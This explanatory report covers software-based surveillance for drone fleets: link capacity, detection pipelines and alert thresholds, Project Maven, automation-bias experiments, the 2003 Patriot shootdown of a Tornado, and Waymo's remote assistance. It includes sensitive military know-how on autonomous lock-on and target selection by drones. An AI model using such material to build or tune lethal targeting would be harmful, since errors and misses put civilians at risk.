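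Sending the video late does not solve the problem, because the backlog keeps growing. If 100 drones produce 110 Mbit/s and the link carries 40, the backlog grows by 70 megabits every second. After ten minutes, a new frame will take more than 17 minutes to arrive. The problem is worse for large surveillance drones. The Navy's Triton can collect 10 to 20 terabytes on one mission. The satellite channel takes 61 hours to carry one terabyte, so even ten terabytes from a flight of 24 hours or less would take 25 days to send.

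A ship may not get a whole satellite channel either, because the Navy shares some links with other organisations. Regional or national priorities can leave Navy analysts with no access at all.

### Spectrum, jamming and silence

Closer to the ground, vehicles usually send video by direct radio, and everyone nearby has to share the same spectrum. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 how much a radio channel can carry without errors:

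*capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)*

Bandwidth here is the width of the spectrum in use, and signal ÷ noise is the strength of the wanted signal divided by the strength of everything else the receiver picks up. If a channel is 10 megahertz wide and the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 10 × log₂(16), or 40 Mbit/s. A hundred drones sharing the channel get 0.4 Mbit/s each, which is too little even for the lower-quality video in the table. At twice the distance in open air, the signal is a quarter as strong and the whole channel carries about 22 Mbit/s. Hills, buildings and imperfect radios reduce this further.

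A jammer adds noise. In the same example, noise ten times as strong as the signal cuts the limit to about 1.4 Mbit/s, which is enough for the entire group to send only one lower-quality stream. A wider channel would help, but other drones, troops and civilian users may already occupy the neighbouring frequencies.

Satellites add delay. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come back down. An operator who tells a drone to turn its camera therefore waits at least half a second to see the result, not counting time for compression, relays or queues. RAND uses "near real time" for delays of a few seconds. A delay that long is fine for watching a building, but the operator may lose a motorcycle that turns off the road.

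Some vehicles also have to stay silent so that an enemy cannot locate them by their transmissions. Streaming video keeps a drone's transmitter on for the whole flight, while a short report takes only a fraction of a second to send. Seawater blocks most radio, so an underwater vehicle is even more limited. It can send data by sound, but typically too slowly for video, and an enemy may hear it. Surfacing to use radio makes the vehicle easier to find.

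### Moving perception on board

These limits give designers a strong reason to put the detector on the vehicle. An onboard detector examines every frame before the radio link can lose any, and the vehicle sends only detections or small image crops. The detector can also keep working while the link is down.

The Air Force had to limit what it sent even before detectors were good enough to choose the data. At five frames a second, the low end of the estimates RAND cites, and 24 bits per pixel, ARGUS's 1.8-gigapixel camera would produce more than 200 Gbit/s before compression. That is over 5,000 times the usable capacity of the Navy's satellite channel. The Air Force therefore planned to send analysts selected windows instead of the full picture.

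In Ukraine, jamming forces drones to do the same work on board. VPK.name's *Ukraine Leads the AI Race* (2026), a Russian repost of a British Forces News report, describes how some attack drones finish a mission without their operator. The operator marks a target, and the drone's computer stores the target's outline, colour and texture. When jamming breaks the link, software compares each new frame with the stored pattern and steers the drone to keep the target in the centre of the image. A person has seen the target at least once, but nobody can intervene if the drone then locks on to a similar vehicle nearby.

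On other drones, software may also choose the target. A representative of Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology programme, said that Russia's V2U uses an on-board Nvidia computer to identify and attack targets without human involvement, Dnes.bg reports. This claim comes from one side of the war, but a drone that works this way does not need to send anyone a picture before it attacks. The representative also warned that such "blind" strikes could put civilians at greater risk.

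When a vehicle sends only detections, the raw data may not survive for anyone to inspect later. A small drone can easily store its video on a memory card, since an hour at 19 Mbit/s takes up less than nine gigabytes. But an attack drone destroys its card on impact, the enemy may recover the card from a drone that crashes, and software on a long mission may record over old footage. Even if the vehicle returns safely, someone has to copy the files, and by then the commander may have acted on the detections.

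Losing the rest of the footage matters most when the detector misses launchers. An investigator can use the crops to check whether the launchers it reported were real, but needs the rest of the footage to find any it missed. Without that footage, a mission with many misses can look the same as a flight over empty ground.

Ukraine keeps far more video than most forces, but it checks some events much more thoroughly than others. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that troops upload footage of their strikes to DELTA and Brave1 specialists verify the results. Recorded drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, or roughly one every ten seconds that month. Footage that proves a hit does not show what the software missed earlier in the flight.

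### More analysts, better compression or fibre-optic cable

An armed force could hire more people to watch the video, but they could watch only the footage that the link delivers. The force would also need about 430 staff to keep one person watching each of 100 feeds around the clock, which would defeat the purpose of having one operator direct 100 drones. Placing analysts near the aircraft could ease the link problem, and RAND describes Air Force plans to do this for wide-area video, though it would put the analysts closer to the fighting.

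If better compression halved the bitrate, the Navy's satellite channel could carry 72 lower-quality streams instead of 36, but only four in high definition. A smaller stream also has a better chance of getting through jamming. However, compression does not give analysts more time, and heavy compression may remove the faint edge of a camouflage net that would have revealed a launcher.

Fibre-optic cable improves the link more. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, which carries commands one way and video the other as light. A jammer has no radio link to disrupt, the drone can stay radio-silent, and the operator gets a sharp picture. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in *Unmanned Tech Brief*, reports that neither side has found an effective countermeasure, although rising component prices have led Ukraine to change how it buys these drones. The spool adds weight and limits range, and the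 fibre can snag or break, so it suits a short attack flight much better than a day-long patrol. A force could in principle run 100 fibres into one bunker and receive 100 clear pictures, but it would still need enough people to watch them.

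## How software took over the watching

An armed force that lacks the people to watch a hundred clear sensor feeds can have software watch them instead. The software works as a pipeline in which each stage does one job on the previous stage's output and passes on less data than it received. Some stages run on the vehicle and others on the ground. Designers sometimes merge or repeat stages, but the order is usually much the same.

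### One launcher, eight stages

Suppose a missile launcher stands at the edge of a wood, and a passing drone has it in view for 20 seconds. The camera converts the light into a grid of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 30 times a second. The launcher is about 12 pixels long. Anything outside the camera's view is already lost, along with any detail smaller than a pixel.

The detector examines one frame at a time. It is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on many thousands of pictures in which people have marked the objects, adjusting the numbers until its output matches the marks. In use, a typical detector proposes thousands of boxes per frame, each with a label and a score, then discards those with very low scores and those that overlap a higher-scoring one. It passes on only the remaining boxes, with their labels and scores, and not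 the rest of the picture.

Many detectors shrink the frame first, for example to 640 pixels across, because a smaller picture takes less computing. The launcher is then four pixels long and may look no different from a lorry. Cutting the frame into tiles and examining each at full size avoids this, but needs several times as much computing. Detectors also choose labels from a fixed list, so one trained to recognise launchers, tanks and lorries cannot report a woman leaving a parcel, even if the camera shows her clearly.

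The tracker links boxes from successive frames. It uses an object's recent movement to predict its next position, then looks for a box close to that point. The launcher's 20 seconds in view can produce up to 600 boxes, which the tracker condenses into a single track with a position, a speed and a label. To remove flickers, a tracker may ignore anything that the detector finds in fewer than, say, three of five consecutive frames. This rule removes many false alarms, but it also removes a launcher that showed through a gap in the trees for only two frames.

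Next, the software combines tracks from different sensors and vehicles on one map, which engineers call sensor fusion. If three drones film the launcher and a radar detects it too, the operator should see one object instead of four. The software merges tracks whose positions, times and speeds agree closely enough. But if each position may be off by 40 metres, it can mistake two launchers parked 30 metres apart for one. Fusion also usually replaces several scores with one, which hides disagreement between sensors that can be a sign of deception.

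The software then applies the alert threshold and drops every object whose combined score is too low. It ranks the rest, often by multiplying each score by a weight for importance. With a weight of 10 for launchers and 1 for lorries, a doubtful launcher with a score of 0.4 gets 4 points and ranks above a near-certain lorry, which gets 0.9. Operators may never look at an object at the bottom of a long list, so they can miss a launcher that is ranked too low almost as easily as one that the threshold removed.

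The resulting alert might contain a label, a score, a position, a time and a small picture cropped from the video. Twenty seconds of uncompressed high-definition video is about 30 gigabits. If the crop is 50 kilobytes, the operator receives about 1/75,000 of the original data.

The alert appears on the operator's screen as an icon on a map and a line in a list. The U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes a display for soldiers who control several ground robots. The display shows communications coverage, terrain, enemy locations and critical alerts, and its designers want to avoid overwhelming the soldier with data. An operator who wants to see more than the cropped image has to request the video, which the vehicle can send only if it has kept the recording and still has a link.

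### How many alerts are real

Engineers describe the performance of a pipeline like this with a few ratios:

*detection rate = real objects reported ÷ all real objects*

*false-alarm rate = other objects reported ÷ all other objects*

*share of alerts that are real = real objects reported ÷ all alerts*

The share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of candidate objects that are real, as well as on the software. If *D* is the detection rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *p* the base rate, then:

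*share of alerts that are real = (D × p) ÷ (D × p + F × (1 − p))*

Suppose 100 drones produce 6,000 candidate objects an hour, six of which are real launchers, and the software has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each hour, it reports an average of 5.7 launchers and about 60 of the other 5,994 objects. The operator therefore receives about 66 alerts an hour, of which about 9% are real, and has about 55 seconds for each.

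Even with such a low false-alarm rate, more than nine alerts in ten are false because there are a thousand candidates for every launcher. To stay below the 70% workload limit mentioned earlier, the operator can spend only about 38 seconds on each check, not the full 55. Alerts also arrive unevenly. If they come at random, about one minute in ten will bring three or more.

A false-alarm rate can be measured per frame, per object or per hour of flight, and the choice makes a great difference. The 1% in this example is per object, after the tracker has combined many frames into each track. At 30 frames a second, 100 drones produce 10.8 million frames an hour, so a detector that raised a false alarm in only one frame out of 10,000 would still raise 1,080 an hour. A manufacturer's figure is of little use to a buyer who does not know which unit it uses.

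A second sensor can reduce false alerts or missed launchers, depending on how the software combines the two sensors' reports. Suppose a radar has the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate as the camera, and the two sensors' errors are unrelated. If the software raises an alert only when both sensors report a launcher, about 90% of the alerts are real and the operator gets only six an hour, but the detection rate falls to about 90%. If a report from either sensor is enough, the detection rate rises to 99.75%, but the operator gets about 125 alerts an hour. In practice, the same conditions often cause errors in both sensors, so a real pair would gain less than this. Dense trees, for example, can hide a launcher from a camera and from many radars.

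### What a higher threshold hides

An operator who is tired of false alarms can ask for a higher threshold. To see what that costs, assume that the scores of launchers and of other objects each follow a bell curve of the same width. This is a common textbook simplification. If the curves are far enough apart to give 95% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, moving the threshold has these effects:

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alerts per hour | Share real | Time per alert | Launchers missed per day, out of 144 |
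|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 306 | 2% | 12 seconds | 1 |
| 1% | 95% | 66 | 9% | 55 seconds | 7 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 11 | 45% | 5.5 minutes | 27 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 4 | 86% | 14 minutes | 58 |

When the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the operator's work gets much easier. Alerts drop from 66 an hour to 11, nearly half of them are real, and the operator has time to look at each one properly. But the software also misses 20 more launchers a day. Missed launchers produce no alerts, so a commander who judges the system by its alerts will conclude that it has improved.

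A very low threshold can still leave real targets unseen because it produces more alerts than an operator can check. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 306 alerts arrive every hour, and an operator who needs 30 seconds for each can check 120. Ranking then determines which alerts the operator sees, and a real launcher among the other 186 goes unseen even though the software found it.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do. A force that fears a surprise missile attack may accept a long list of false alarms and assign more people to check them. A force with one operator and a hundred drones has a strong incentive to raise the threshold until that person can check the whole list, even if that means more misses.

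### Project Maven

The US military's best-known attempt to automate this work began in April 2017. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work signed a memo that set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge of pursuing uses for AI (Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). The project became known as Maven. It initially aimed to automate the processing of drone video, according to Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*.

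Maven's first product went to the Middle East in December 2017, where it looked for people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagles, small reconnaissance drones. Defense One (reposted by Deep Blue Horizon, 2017) reported that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and a handful of software updates. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats the 80% figure and adds that the team connected the software to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool.

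The improvement was fast, but a single accuracy figure does not separate misses from false alarms. In the example with 6,000 candidate objects, software that never reported anything would be correct on 5,994 of them, which is 99.9% accuracy. If "80% accurate" meant instead that the software detected 80% of the launchers and wrongly reported 20% of everything else, the operator would receive about 1,200 alerts an hour, of which only five would be real.

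Google was the original AI contractor. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed an open letter against the work, and the company did not renew its contract, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company, has since become the main technology contractor. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors on one display and helps staff pass a target along from detection to attack.

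The change from watching video to choosing targets was deliberate. Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book about Project Maven, says Cukor wanted to deliver AI straight to the people running operations, bypassing the intelligence organisations whose analysts had watched the Predators' video (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*).

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise with soldiers from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps at a command post in North Carolina. Software scanned satellite images, flagged a decommissioned tank as a possible target and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. When they agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. This counts as human verification because the soldiers could see the image. They were also examining satellite images themselves, so they had some chance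 of noticing a target that the software had missed.

Probasco reports that soldiers using Maven also noticed that it performed worse when the weather changed. They told the developers, who then improved the software for different conditions. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* reports that algorithms trained in one environment also fail in another. A detector trained on desert footage learns little about recognizing a vehicle under snow, and it may still give its wrong answers high confidence scores.

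### Maven in 2026

Manson says that every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American military operations around the world) now uses the Maven Smart System. It combines computer vision with large language models, which let people question it in ordinary English. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports from a September conference that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Senior Pentagon official James Mazol linked the increase to the war with Iran, which began during that period. In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, meaning one with an established place in its plans and budget.

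Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. According to Manson, US Central Command, which runs the campaign, says AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. She notes, however, that the pace of the strikes may not be due to AI.

These figures measure speed and volume. The 13,000 targets struck may include places that the software or its users had wrongly identified. Harper's report of the conference gives no accuracy figure, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, according to Newsmax. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Former officials say in the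 same article, O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems largely did what their designers had programmed them to do, but that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use, is more critical. It examines US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 after training on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians. A companion article by the same reporter, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), also finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. But the number of strikes that Maven supported is still classified, so nobody outside the government can tell whether civilian deaths rose because of the software or for some other reason, such as more strikes or looser rules.

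CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that governments should treat software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If they did, changing the alert threshold would mean changing how a weapon works. At present, an operator or contractor might treat the threshold as a display setting.

### What the person does in newer systems

Maven's users mostly consider targets that the software proposes. The Pentagon's newer project, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO), is meant to turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of vehicles. It began on 13 January 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a prize competition worth up to $100 million. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said that commanders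 should describe in plain language the effects they want, the constraints, the timing and the priorities, and that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

The department announced progress on 19 November 2026. Its statement, reported in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), describes one operator directing different kinds of unmanned vehicles across domains such as air and sea. The department will publish the results when the competition ends. Neither announcement gives the size of the fleet or explains how the operator would check a detection against the video.

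According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could work with a range of vehicles. Lower workload is a sensible goal, but a supplier can also achieve it by raising the alert threshold. In the earlier table, the version with the fewest alerts would be the easiest to use and would miss 58 launchers a day. A workload score is hard to interpret unless the evaluators also count misses. NextGenDefense reports that the software must also fuse data from across the fleet in real time. Many vehicles' detections would then pass through one process, where an error could affect the picture for the entire fleet.

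In Ukraine, swarming software lets a group of drones carry out the kind of task that single attack drones already complete without their operator. A person selects the target or area, and the drones coordinate their positions and timing among themselves. The operator may see the target clearly before the attack but very little of what each drone sees once the attack begins.

The 96-drone claim that CETC and Chinese state media make for a system called Atlas remains unverified. Even if true, it does not establish whether the operator selects each target, approves targets that the software selects, or only starts the mission.

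### Where software does better than people

Software has advantages over a person with too many screens. A detector performs the same calculations on the last frame of a 20-hour flight as on the first, so it does not have the vigilance decrement that researchers find in people, even after long periods in which nothing happens. Its miss rate also does not rise just because targets are rare, as people's did in the baggage experiment. However, rarity does lower the share of its alerts that are real, which may wear down the person who has to check them.

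Software can also examine video that nobody would otherwise see. By the earlier rough calculation, one person glancing at 100 feeds would find about 3.5% of the targets. Suppose a mediocre detector finds 60% of the targets on all 100 feeds, and the operator accepts 70% of the real ones it reports. Together they find 42%, or 12 times as many. These percentages are illustrative, but the gap is wide enough that the detector could be much worse and still help.

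Software's advantage shrinks when a person can give one feed full attention. A well-trained detector may still do better on routine targets, such as a common type of vehicle on open ground in good weather, especially after several hours of watching. A person has an advantage with an unusual vehicle or odd behaviour because people aren't limited to a list of labels. A fair comparison would give analysts and software the same video, with known targets, and count the misses and false alarms of each.

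Probasco compares staffing instead. In exercises using Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the wartime cell. The reduction is large, but it may overstate the detectors' contribution, because much of it probably came from replacing manual requests and approvals with a digital process, and an exercise is easier than a war.

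Army leaders want to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one. That is not much more than the 55 seconds available to the operator with 66 alerts an hour, and as well as recognising the target, someone has to judge whether it is lawful to attack and who else is nearby.

A 2019 raid in Syria shows the value and limits of the software's wider coverage. US special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of the surveillance focused there. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, according to Manson's book, which Shabibi cites. The ground commander then called in an attack on the vehicle.

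The software had found a real vehicle, so it had succeeded as a detector. Barakat, a farm labourer who was in the vehicle, told the American broadcaster NPR that two friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

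## What is lost when people check alerts instead of feeds

In the Baghdadi raid, the ground commander could attack the vehicle that Maven had found or leave it alone. If both Maven and the surveillance crews had missed a second vehicle, the commander could not have made any decision about it. People who check alerts instead of feeds can likewise reject a false alarm, but they can't catch a miss, because the software never shows them the missed object.

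Let *D* be the share of real objects that the software detects, *A* the share of those detected objects that a person accepts when checking the alerts, and *H* the share of all real objects that the person would find by watching the feeds unaided.

*found by checking alerts = D × A*

*found by the software or by a person watching the feeds = 1 − (1 − D) × (1 − H)*

Suppose the software detects 90 of 100 launchers. If a person checks the alerts and accepts nine in ten of the genuine ones, 81 detections remain. If the person instead watches the feeds, they might find only half of all launchers. But if their errors are unrelated to the software's, they find five of the ten it missed, so together they find 95.

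Checking alerts, however carefully, can't raise the total above 90, but it does remove false alarms. In the earlier example, with about 60 false alerts an hour, a person who rejected nine in ten of them would leave six. That matters a great deal if a false alarm could lead to an attack on a farmer's lorry.

### What the alert leaves out

Suppose a launcher under a camouflage net gets a score of 0.3 and the alert threshold is 0.5. The map shows an empty wood, so the commander sends a supply convoy past it. The operator has handled every alert correctly and has no reason to think anything is wrong.

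Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which people act on its wrong advice. Studies of aviation and monitoring tasks have found both, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Even when the software does find an object, the alert leaves out most of what surrounded it. A crop of 100 by 100 pixels covers about half a percent of a high-definition frame, and it is a still picture. Houthi attack boats have carried dummies to pass for fishing crews. A seated dummy can look the same as a seated fisherman in a still picture, but a minute of video might show that nobody on board had moved.

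Checking an alert properly also takes time. At 66 alerts an hour, an operator who spends five minutes on a suspicious boat will find about five more alerts waiting. Understanding an unfamiliar situation can take even longer. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, cite an experiment in remote driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds. They also point out an irony in giving the machine more control when its operator is overloaded, because operators tend to be overloaded when events become complicated, which is when human judgment may be needed most.

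Some claims about rushed checks are probably exaggerated. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to consider each target proposed by Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels human commanders had agreed to accept. Researchers have also not settled whether time pressure makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, calls the evidence ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

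### How often people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers often measure it by counting how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice from the software. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where people also look for small signs in grey images.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms, and the researchers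 recorded how often readers still rated those scans as unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | The same scans with a false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

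Experience helped in both experiments, but even the most experienced mammogram readers did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. These readers had the mammogram in front of them. An operator who sees only a cropped image has less evidence to contradict the software.

The numbers don't transfer directly to drones. The mammogram suggestions were simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate for a commercial product. Each brain-scan percentage is based on only 30 readings.

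*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found milder effects in an experiment with X-ray images. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. On those averages, the feedback would lower accuracy on balance only if it were wrong more than about three-quarters of the time.

Whether a study finds automation bias may also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their jobs. A trained operator who cares about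 the outcome may therefore check more carefully than the worst results suggest.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested the question on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. The images partly or wholly hid some of the features.

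Participants gave an answer and then usually received advice, which could be right or wrong. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and the experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. The rates are 6.5% and 11.6% in the paper's text, but 14% and 23% in its summary tables. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been well tested (8.5%) than when it had not (4.6%), whereas the public's rate was nearly the same in both cases. Neither group of young people responded very differently to AI and human advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better-calibrated trust.

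The cadets may also have changed their answers less because they were better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to what people would get by guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Participants also had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas an operator who checks alerts usually sees the software's label first, which may make it harder to form an independent view.

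Two other findings suggest how the job can encourage automation bias. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An operator who has to request a video before rejecting an alert must make a similar effort. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. So an operator may check a good detector less carefully than a mediocre one.

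### A Tornado labelled as a missile

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down the second of two British Tornado jets returning to a base in Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters.

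Several things went wrong together. The aircraft's identification equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed, but FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it appeared to be working normally, so the crew had no warning. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also too broad, and its rules of engagement did too little to protect a friendly aircraft whose equipment had failed.

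The software produced the wrong label, and the battery's operators accepted it and fired. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, and that nobody had been negligent. If that is right, the procedures let a wrong classification pass a human check even though the operators followed them.

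*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, blames the way the Army prepared its Patriot missile operators. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgment. Operators learned to react quickly and to trust the system, which had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003, the system misclassified coalition aircraft twice, and three people were killed. CSET says that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had to confirm the engagement and did so on a wrongly identified track.

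Better training would have helped only up to a point. A Patriot operator who identifies a track by hand uses the same information as the software, namely the track's location, speed, radio emissions and response to the identification challenge. The Tornado's failed equipment could therefore have misled a careful operator too. For a second opinion to be worth much, the person needs information the software doesn't have, such as a camera picture or a list of friendly aircraft due back that night.

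### One fault in every vehicle

A fleet offers a different kind of second opinion, since several vehicles can look at the same object. Suppose each vehicle has a 10% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that three vehicles all miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if the vehicles run the same model and share all their errors, the chance that all three miss it is still 10%.

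Most fleets fall between these extremes. Let *s* be the share of encounters in which all the vehicles succeed or fail together, *p* the miss rate of one view and *n* the number of views. If errors are independent in the remaining encounters, then:

*chance that every view misses = s × p + (1 − s) × pⁿ*

| Share of encounters with a common outcome | Three views all miss | Ten views all miss |
|---|---|---|
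| 0% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5.05% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Even if the drones are bound to succeed or fail together in only one encounter out of ten, three drones all miss a target about 11 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and sending seven more hardly helps. Drones with identical software don't always make identical errors, because one can see a launcher that trees hide from another. But if the training data contained no launchers under snow, all the drones may miss the same snow-covered launcher from every angle.

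A fault in shared software is present in every vehicle at the same time. Human crews share errors too, especially if they had the same instructor and briefing, but they differ in experience, and a tired analyst on one crew doesn't make the others tired. However, a good software update can correct every vehicle, which is much faster than retraining a thousand people.

### The robotaxi and the school bus

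Robotaxis provide the best public record of people checking what software asks them to check. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents answering requests from its 3,000 cars. In a reply to Senator Markey, Waymo says the software may send a request even when it could confidently proceed without help. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle.

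Waymo has agents in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It tests their knowledge for each type of request, retrains them every six months and suspends their certification after a mistake. It measures their performance by correctness and handling time. An agent therefore has some incentive to answer quickly as well as accurately, although Waymo doesn't say how it weighs the two.

Remote assistance is not meant to prevent a collision that is seconds away. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car struck a student who was crossing the road, causing minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the remote agent called 911 after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb.

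*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) summarises answers from seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether an agent handles a few requests an hour or a constant stream. Waymo says only that the rate per mile has fallen.

In the senator's report, the companies' average one-way delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad. At Motional, data took 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the agent and 80 to return. Research cited in the report suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but according to the report, nobody has established a safe limit for remote assistance.

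All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on that. The fullest account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a probable cause.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, so Texas law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

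The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

The software had correctly decided to stop, but it reversed that decision after a person gave it a wrong answer. The software could have rejected the answer. An operator who rejects a genuine alert removes a correct detection in the same way.

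The senator asks in the report whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Waymo's overseas agents hold Philippine licences, but this agent was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to explain the wrong answer, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car moved off. The NTSB has not said what pictures the agent saw, how long the agent looked at them or why the answer was wrong.

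A narrow question may have made the mistake more likely. A driver approaching the bus would probably notice it slowing down, children waiting and the arms swinging out. The agent joined after the car had stopped and was asked a yes-or-no question. But a narrow question can also work well, because it directs the agent's attention to the bus's signals. No one can judge the system as a whole until Waymo publishes how often agents answer such questions correctly.

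The January incident was one of many. By early December 2025, Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes in the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). School Bus Fleet, citing a letter from the school district, reports that five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. On 10 December Waymo notified the federal road-safety regulator of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles.

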